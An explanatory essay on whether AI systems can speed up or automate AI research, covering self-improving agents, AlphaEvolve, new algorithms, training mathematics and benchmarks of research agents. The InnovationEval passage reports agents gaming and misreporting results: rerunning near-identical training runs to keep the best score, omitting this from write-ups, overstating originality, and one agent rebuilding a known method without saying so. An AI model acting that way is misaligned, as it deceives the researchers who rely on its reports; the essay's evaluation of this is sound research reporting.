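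Each round begins by choosing an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores or few descendants are more likely to be chosen. The chosen agent reads the records of its tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent first attempts ten coding tasks. If it passes, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200. Any new agent that still works and can edit code joins the archive, even if its score is low.

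After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original. It had learned to view files by line, replace specific pieces of text, make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best one. The archive was useful because the best agent's ancestors included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

Choosing the highest score out of many attempts tends to exaggerate progress. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller. The SWE-bench figures also come from a subset of tasks and may be somewhat inflated.

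Most of the improvement was real, though. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it. Its harness also raised the SWE-bench score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improved agents were better at making further improvements. In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the modifications, instead of the agents it produced. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is good evidence for a feedback loop, but a limited one. The language model and the rules for choosing agents stayed the same throughout. A run took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the top commercial systems.

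Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. But Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the Darwin Gödel Machine who has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak that there was about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

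The Darwin Gödel Machine became practical by dropping the part of Schmidhuber's design that used mathematics. It requires programming skill and a set of tests, but no theorems.

### What AlphaEvolve saved

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies a similar evolutionary search to algorithms. It keeps a population of programs, as described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The programs that score well become the starting points for further changes.

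Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several uses of the system in the company's own infrastructure. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one of the kernels (small, heavily used programs) in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. It also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used program that does part of a language model's computation, by up to 32.5%. It discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

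The difference between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If the kernel originally took a share f of training time, then

f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time, though the figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 8% because the published 1% is rounded. Even making it instant would have saved no more than that. The team had picked a significant part of the program. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov says they look for critical pieces where a speed-up will have as much impact as possible.

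AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical discovery was a separate result. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Large matrices can be split into 4×4 blocks again and again, and after seven rounds of splitting the saving grows to 13%:

1 − (48/49)⁷ ≈ 0.13

But companies rarely train models with either method. Both require extra additions, move more data, and can increase rounding errors, so ordinary matrix multiplication usually runs better on AI chips. The 1% came from arranging ordinary multiplication to suit the chip.

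*Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, a newsletter post from December 2025, revisits its author's earlier question of whether AlphaEvolve was the beginning of recursive self-improvement. The post concedes that this now seems too optimistic, but compares dismissing a 1% gain to ignoring the first few hundred infections in a pandemic. The comparison holds only if each saving leads to more savings, and a 1% faster training run does little to help find the next one. Matching the 1.57-fold yearly gain in training efficiency that Patel and Han measured would take about 45 separate savings of 1%, or almost one a week.

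AlphaEvolve may contribute more by saving engineers' time. DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips, and that in two days it found better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It says that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, which suggests that the gains are larger where specialists have not already tuned the code.

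People still have to specify the goal. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### The new algorithms of October 2026

In autumn 2026 AI systems found faster algorithms for problems that computer scientists had studied for decades. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) improved on the textbook methods for two of them. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for a network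 of n points. Many researchers believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

Claude discovered the central algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found a way to solve the problem the constructions relied on. It wrote 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and Claude verified the main theorems in Lean.

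The algorithm multiplies a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product matter. Fast matrix multiplication normally breaks a problem into smaller ones repeatedly and computes every entry. The new algorithm skips any smaller problem that contributes only to unwanted entries. Many wanted entries share the remaining smaller problems, so the total work falls below the number of entries in the full product. Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM and APSP into problems of this kind.

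The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the saving in 3SUM before constant factors is

1 − (10⁹)^(−0.0008) ≈ 1.6%

For a network with a million points, the saving in APSP is

1 − (10⁶)^(−0.0005) ≈ 0.7%

The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new algorithm to halve the work for 3SUM, even ignoring constant factors. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their constant factors "enormous" and the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form", so the old methods will be faster at any realistic size.

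The exponents will probably improve. Much of the saving disappears in the conversions between problems, which researchers designed to prove that problems were hard rather than to solve them quickly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that a more direct route would keep the full saving for APSP and bring the exponent to about 2.9983. That would raise the saving for a million points to 2.3%, before constant factors.

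Neither problem takes up a noticeable share of the time needed to train a language model. This means f in Amdahl's law is close to zero, so even a practical algorithm would barely shorten training.

Attention is the part of a language model that most resembles the new matrix problem. It compares each token with the others by multiplying two thin matrices, and some versions compute only selected entries. But the new algorithm works only if the narrow side of these matrices is at most about N^0.12 for a text of N tokens. For a million tokens, that limit is about 5, whereas language models commonly use widths of 64 or 128.

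The refuted hypotheses also supported claims that other problems were hard, and some of those claims now need new evidence. A claim about attention was similarly affected. *Fast RoPE Attention* (2025) describes earlier work showing that an algorithm can compute attention in almost linear time if the numbers involved are small enough. For larger numbers, the argument that no algorithm could do much better than n² time relied on the strong exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles.

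Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, report that OpenAI proved in late October that the weaker exponential-time hypothesis is false. The strong version implies the weaker one, so the strong version is false too. It can therefore no longer be used to rule out fast attention, but disproving it does not provide a fast algorithm.

### Faster Fourier transforms

The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and the standard fast method takes about n log n steps. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI published an algorithm on October 6 that needs very slightly fewer. In November the company proved that about n√(log n) arithmetic operations are enough, and that no method of the standard type can use fewer.

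In theory this saves much more than the other two results. For a million numbers, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

| Problem | Old count | New count | Size | Saving before constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | A billion numbers | 1.6% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | A million points | 0.7% |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n√(log n) | A million numbers | 78% |

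The 78% saving would disappear if the new method's constant factor were 4.5 times that of the old one. Counting arithmetic also leaves out the time chips spend moving data. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) found in *FlashFFTConv* that ordinary fast Fourier transforms used AI chips inefficiently. They reorganised the calculation around the chips' matrix-multiplication units and made some operations up to 7.93 times as fast. This required no new theorem about the number of steps.

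Standard transformers don't use Fourier transforms, so a faster transform would not make them cheaper to train, but it might make a different design more attractive. Some models for long sequences use convolutions, which combine nearby and distant parts of a sequence with a fixed filter, and compute them quickly with Fourier transforms. Fu and colleagues say these models reason well but run more slowly than the best-optimised transformers. A practical version of the new algorithm could narrow that gap, though a calculation of today's training costs would not include this benefit.

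### Mathematics that did speed up training

Some mathematics has reduced the compute needed for training, and the best examples come from theory about training. One is Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the model's weights.

The gradient for one layer of a model is a matrix G, which can be written as

G = UΣVᵀ

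U and V describe directions in which the weights could move, and Σ gives the gradient's strength in each. A few directions usually dominate, so an ordinary update moves the weights relatively little in the others. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal by replacing G with a matrix close to UVᵀ.

Calculating U and V exactly is slow on AI chips. But mathematicians have known for decades that repeatedly applying a suitable polynomial to the matrix pushes every strength σ towards 1, and this takes only matrix multiplication. A textbook choice is 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which needs seven steps to raise a strength of 0.1 to 0.97. Muon uses

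3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵

which gets from 0.1 to 0.99 in two. The price is that the strengths never settle at exactly 1 and instead end up between about 0.7 and 1.2. Jordan found by experiment that this did no harm to training. Theory supplied the general method, and trial and error showed how much accuracy the method could do without.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that the Muon optimizer needed about half as much computing power as the usual one, AdamW, to reach the same result. Researchers at Stanford University, who tuned both optimizers carefully, found a smaller advantage that shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew. Even a 1.1-times advantage saves 9%, well above the 1% from AlphaEvolve's kernel.

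Another example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. A value that works well for a small model can ruin the training of a large one, and companies cannot afford to train a large model dozens of times to find the right value. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues published rules, known as μP, for transferring such settings from small models to large ones.

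A single unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Common optimizers change every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes tend to reinforce one another, so the unit's output moves by about ηn. If η is 0.001, the output moves by about 0.26 in a layer with 256 inputs and by 8.2 in one with 8,192. To keep the movement the same, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/n, to about 0.00003 for the larger layer.

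Yang and Hu's team tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the resulting settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. The derivation only covers wider layers, so developers need other rules for deeper models or longer training, which they often find by fitting curves to experiments.

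### Theory and trial

Nobody has measured how much AI progress comes from theory, but the available evidence suggests that it is the smaller share. Patel and Han found that better data had saved more computing power than better model design, and developers choose data mostly by trying selections and seeing which works. Many design changes also came from trial and error. Most leading open models use a component that Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020 after it did well in tests. Shazeer offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

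AI training depends on long-established mathematics. Every training run uses calculus to work out how each weight affects the error, and reinforcement learning relies on the policy gradient. Another breakthrough of that kind would be worth far more than a faster kernel. Theory can also reduce the compute needed for trials. μP, for example, lets researchers learn from a small model what they would otherwise have to test on a large one.

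The mathematics behind Muon is much easier than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since equalising the strengths takes a page of linear algebra. Guessing that this would help was harder, and only training runs could show that the guess was right. A model that is brilliant at proofs could probably suggest many more ideas like this, but AI companies would still have to pay for experiments to find out which ones work.

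## Whether AI research can be automated as mathematics has been

An AI system that could choose and run training experiments by itself would speed up AI research even if it proved no theorems. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects such systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026 Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but changed this forecast in large part because progress in mathematics was so fast.

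### Patel's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are very good at well-scoped problems with checkable answers.
2. AI research is full of such problems, because researchers have numbers that track progress, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen.
3. AI companies want whatever makes models better or cheaper, and have no interest in theory for its own sake.
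4. Therefore AI will take over AI research much as it has taken over proving theorems.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. Raising the probability of the right token from 25% to 50% lowers the loss on it from 1.39 to 0.69. Researchers use text the model wasn't trained on, so that it can't score well by memorising. The calculation requires no human judgement, so an agent can make a change, train a small model and check whether the loss fell.

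The premise about mathematics is hard to dispute after 2026, and the long record of trial and error in model design supports the premise about theory. It is much less certain how much of AI research consists of measurable problems, and some researchers think defining the measure is the hard part. Even if good measures exist, the premises only imply that AI will take over the measurable part of AI research. To reach the conclusion, Patel also has to assume that this part is nearly all of the work, or that AI will learn to do the rest. By Amdahl's law, if 80% of the work were measurable and AI made that part instant, research would still go only five times as fast.

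Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up research, including an acceleration at Anthropic measured by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. These figures show how heavily the researchers rely on agents, but don't measure how much sooner they get results.

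One of Patel's examples is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Earlier translation models mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow and lost information over long passages. In 2014 researchers had added attention, which lets a model draw directly on any word in the source sentence. In 2015 others found that networks with many layers train well if each layer adds its output to its input. The Google team replaced word-by-word processing with attention. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

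If Douglas is right, the missing step was mainly to combine known ideas, and models have been making discoveries of that kind in mathematics. Testing the combination was also easy, because the smaller version of the transformer took only 12 hours to train on eight chips and translation already had a standard score. But the right combination is much easier to see in hindsight. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten ideas from a list of 100. No company could test them all, so a person or a model has to guess which few are worth trying.

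### Ord on mathematics beyond proof

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI has yet to show this kind of judgement even in mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, software has taken over most routine algebra in the last 40 years, and AI is now taking over proof. In Ord's view, the most important work still remains, which is asking the right questions and opening new fields.

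Ord points out that the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that worked through statements in order, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the good questions without going through all the bad ones.

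Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in posing the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the yes-or-no question of whether it is true contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. But this is a poor measure of effort, since Riemann's question can be stated in one line and its one-bit answer took 167 years and 17 million lines of Lean.

Ord's point about new fields is stronger. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians extended geometry to higher dimensions, curved spaces and fractals. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet it took two thousand years for anyone to think of them. Ord accepts that AI may soon learn to make such discoveries, but there is very little evidence so far that it can. Without a good test of how well AI asks new questions, developers have no reward to train it on.

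Patel replies that OpenAI's system solved a Millennium problem without any of these abilities. Patel agrees that concepts such as group theory matter more to mathematicians than the exact number of unit distances among n points, but argues that the priorities are reversed in AI research. A company that finds a cheaper way to train a model has what it wants, even if nobody understands why the method works. Working through a long list of possible training methods could therefore be worth a fortune, even though doing the same with conjectures does little for mathematics.

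This is a good answer to the claim that proof-like work is the less important part, but it does not address Ord's point about the number of possibilities, which Ord also applies to scientific hypotheses. An AI company knows it wants a lower loss, but there are far too many possible methods to try them all, and each trial takes hours of computing instead of a microsecond. Patel's forecast therefore depends on how well models choose what to try.

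### What AI researchers expect

In Patel's 2026 interview *Noam Brown*, the OpenAI researcher gives a reason to expect models to improve at such choices. On nearly every reasoning benchmark, models do better when they think for longer. Waiting three years for an answer is impractical, so developers run many agents in parallel. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote a total of 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel estimates that a person would need 4,000 years of full-time work to think that much. Brown says that a team of agents is less efficient than a single agent thinking for longer, because no agent in the team has the whole context. He adds that researchers do not yet understand well how teams of this size scale.

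Extra thinking is most useful when the problem contains everything needed to solve it, as a mathematical conjecture usually does. In AI research, a model can think for a long time about whether a new training method will work, but the answer depends on how the training turns out.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees with Patel about much of the near future. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. Training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, and companies have already cut the cost of running some models by 10–30% after release. Lambert also thinks AI could automate pretraining research in two to three years, or at least the choice of data and model design for today's kind of model.

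But Lambert expects this to make models cheaper and experiments easier, without making the models very different in kind. Lambert thinks researchers at AI companies see engineering improving quickly and wrongly expect the rest of their work to do the same. Without the extra assumption about the rest of the work, Patel's premises support a forecast close to Lambert's.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a similar limit in a discussion published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that a model can write far more code than a person, but that this does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the model has weaker judgement and struggles to check its own work. He also said that each new model fixes some weaknesses, users then discover others, and nobody can predict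 how many times this will happen. In the same discussion, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which models master every benchmark and still struggle with real work, but he thought it unlikely.

### Tuning against a fixed score

Tuning, in which the goal is to improve one number, is the kind of AI research most like proving a given theorem. Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, gives an agent the training code for a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model briefly, checks the result and repeats. According to the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, let an agent tune a model overnight. The agent ran 37 experiments and improved the score by 19%, and the resulting model, with 0.8 billion weights, outperformed one with 1.6 billion.

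*AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system from the bank Morgan Stanley, in which models research a problem, write the code and run a series of experiments. In language-model pretraining, the system reached a loss 22% lower than the same model achieved in a single attempt. It also wrote programs for AI chips that ran 4.4 times as fast on average as those from a standard automatic compiler. Neither comparison was with an expert, so the results show that repeated trials help, but not that the agents tune better than people.

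Tuning may not need a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) gave agents and older search algorithms the same computing budget to tune the small model in autoresearch. One of the older methods, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over possible settings and shifts it towards those that scored well. When both sides chose from the same list of settings, the older methods consistently did better, largely because they avoided settings that ran out of memory. Letting an agent edit the code freely narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with the best models of early 2026. A hybrid that shared CMA-ES's running estimates with a language model did best, even when the model had only 0.8 billion weights.

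Newer models are much better at improving existing programs. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to modify working scientific programs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 tasks. The final scores came from hidden tests, which makes it harder for an agent to win by fitting its program to the examples it has seen.

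### Choosing experiments

Tuning by brute force becomes impractical when each trial is expensive. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, a skill they call experimental taste. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and protecting a model against hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so no model could have seen the answers. The model under test described each experiment to a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of writing the code itself, and received a report of the results.

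Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in all. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = (chip time the expert needed to reach a score) / (chip time the model needed to reach the same score)

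The comparison uses the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If an expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The 2.3 multiplier compares the chip time needed to reach the same score, so it doesn't mean that Opus 5.5's results were 2.3 times as good. Scores usually rise quickly at first and then slowly, so a small lead at the end can take many hours of computing to gain. For example, if every doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to the score and the expert finishes at 1.0, a model that finishes at 1.1 will have reached 1.0 with half the chip time. A result 10% better therefore gives a multiplier of 2.

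The same effect may explain two trends that seem to conflict. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The faster trend is more relevant if computing time is scarce and researchers would eventually get the same result anyway, while the slower one is more relevant if they need better final results.

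Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify the originality of 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as their final answers. Some used a known recipe with new settings, others combined known methods, and a few changed a method's structure. None contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined known methods while only 8% changed a method's structure. The lack of invention therefore does not set the models apart from people working under the same limits. It also fits the transformer example, in which a combination was enough.

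More thinking seemed to help, as Brown would expect, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. The model began to predict results and set conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%, but the confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

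The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

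### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI called InnovationEval. Agents had to invent a method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after pretraining, that would beat a strong existing method. The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the chip time allowed in TasteVal.

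Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. After Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules of the task, 15% was left, and most of that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may understate what the model could do without those limits.

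Both agents exaggerated their results. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs and used the best scores, which makes chance variation look like progress. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew this when they started the reruns. Fable 5 noted that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. Sol's write-up left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

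In mathematics, Lean rejects failed attempts however many there are, but an AI research team that runs a million training experiments and keeps the highest score will probably have kept a fluke. Someone then has to repeat the experiment and read the code, which uses up part of the time the agents saved.

Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and gave Fable 5 the text of the paper in a separate run. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. None of the three matched the original result, so the models had difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

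### Answering an open question

InnovationEval still set a fixed target, since agents had to beat a known method on known measures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set no such target. The researchers gave an agent the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet been published. For each question, the agent had to write a paper good enough for the same conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model has seen before.

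The agents, both running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model credit, extra chip time for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2, "Reject", and the other a 1, "Strong Reject".

The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, needing help only with a bug in the software that controlled them. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but they tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 left before the original deadline, and then argued that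 no such detector was possible. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Other models reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and finished with more than half their credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models can recognise bad research better than they can avoid it, developers could use model reviewers as a reward for training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers would also have rejected a good one.

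Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different controlling software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, the agents in this study did not fake their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

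Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team also acknowledge that they are publicly sceptical of rapid self-improvement. But the reviews are so negative, and so specific about the faults, that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. A more serious limitation is that models have improved since. Opus 5.5's multiplier on TasteVal is nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, and nobody has published a repeat of the Kirgis test with a model that strong.

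### Why the results differ

| Test | Model | Task | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Opus 5.5 | Choose experiments to raise a known score | 40 chip-hours | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| InnovationEval | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 | Invent a training method that beats a known one | 3,000 GPU-hours | 15% of the human method's gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
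| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Answer an open question and write a paper | Six days, $3,000 in credit, chip time | Original authors rejected both papers |

The models were not the same, but this cannot explain all of the difference, because Opus 4.8 also took TasteVal. Its multiplier there was 0.84, close to the best expert attempts, though the confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 1.78. It chose experiments about as efficiently as a good researcher, but it also wrote two papers that researchers thought were clearly bad.

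The agents in TasteVal only chose experiments, while the others had to do everything. Coding was not the obstacle, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as before, when it also wrote and ran the code on the TasteVal tasks. Kirgis's agents ran into trouble with work that the TasteVal agents did not have to do, because Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the question, supplied the data and decided what counted as success.

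Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of this effect by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The models knew that their work would be scored but not how, so they had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts they were compared with had known the score throughout. Still, Opus 5.0 lost only about half its efficiency, which is a much milder failure than having two papers rejected. Even with the score hidden, the models had a definite task, whereas Kirgis's agents also had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

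The human standards also differed. TasteVal compared models with experts who had the same few days and the same chip. InnovationEval compared them with a published method that people had selected because it worked. Kirgis's reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Many human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access would also fail to invent something as good as SDPO. Without results from people working under those limits, the 15% measures how far the models are from a successful innovation, but not how far they are from a typical researcher.

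Prior knowledge can make a model look more inventive than it is. Astra's score in InnovationEval came mainly from remembering SDPO. The task in autoresearch, training a small language model, is also a popular subject online, so an agent can make progress by applying published tricks. That progress is useful to a company that has overlooked those tricks, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen once the agent has tried everything it knows.

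### Which parts of AI research resemble mathematics

AI research most resembles mathematics when researchers have a fixed measure of success and trials are repeatable and need few resources. Such work includes speeding up programs for AI chips, tuning training settings, and comparing datasets or model designs at small scale. Agents already do much of this work well, and TasteVal suggests they can also choose the next trial when each one takes hours. Lambert and Patel agree that AI will probably automate most of this work within a few years.

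Choosing research questions does not yet look as easy to automate as mathematics. In a benchmark from Anthropic, experienced AI safety researchers picked the better proposal from each of a series of pairs. Other researchers agreed with these choices only about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so even experts are much less reliable at judging proposals than Lean is at checking proofs. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. Agreement with people is an imperfect measure, since a brilliant proposal might be one that nobody else had thought of, but a model that often disagrees with experts is more likely to be making mistakes than finding better ideas.

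Political scientists have found a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

AI companies may not need models to choose research questions. People could keep doing that while agents do the rest, and a goal such as cheaper training may stay useful for years. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster progress. Two of that team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that improving scores on fixed measures will make AI systems more efficient but will not produce broad self-improvement.

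The development of models that reason at length before answering gives some support to each side. These models were one of the largest advances of recent years, but an agent trying only to lower the loss on unseen text would not have looked for them. Researchers first had to decide that solving problems was a better target than predicting text. After that, developing the method on checkable problems was the kind of work Patel expects AI to take over.

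Published results do not yet show AI research speeding up as mathematics has. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries in several fields. The rate had risen somewhat for mathematical results and sharply for software vulnerabilities, but not dramatically for optimisations, the category closest to the tuning that agents do well. But AI companies have good reason to keep such improvements secret, so most of them may be missing from the public record.

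## Telling whether a new model is better

Once Lean accepts a proof, developers know the proof is correct, but they have no such check for whether a change makes a model better. They have to train a model with the change, give it test questions and compare its score with the old model's. Chance affects both scores, and each is only a proxy metric, a measurable substitute for what the developers care about.

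A few improvements are easy to check. If a new kernel gives the same outputs as the old one, developers only need to time it. But changes to training data, training methods or model design alter what the model writes, so someone has to decide whether the new answers are better.

### How many questions a comparison takes

Suppose a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those the test could have asked. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is then

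SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a second model of similar ability answers n other questions, its score has its own chance error, and the standard error of the difference between the two is

SE of the difference = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

A common rule is to believe a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. Near 50% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so a one-point gain meets that standard when

0.01 = 2 × √(0.5/n), which gives n = 20,000

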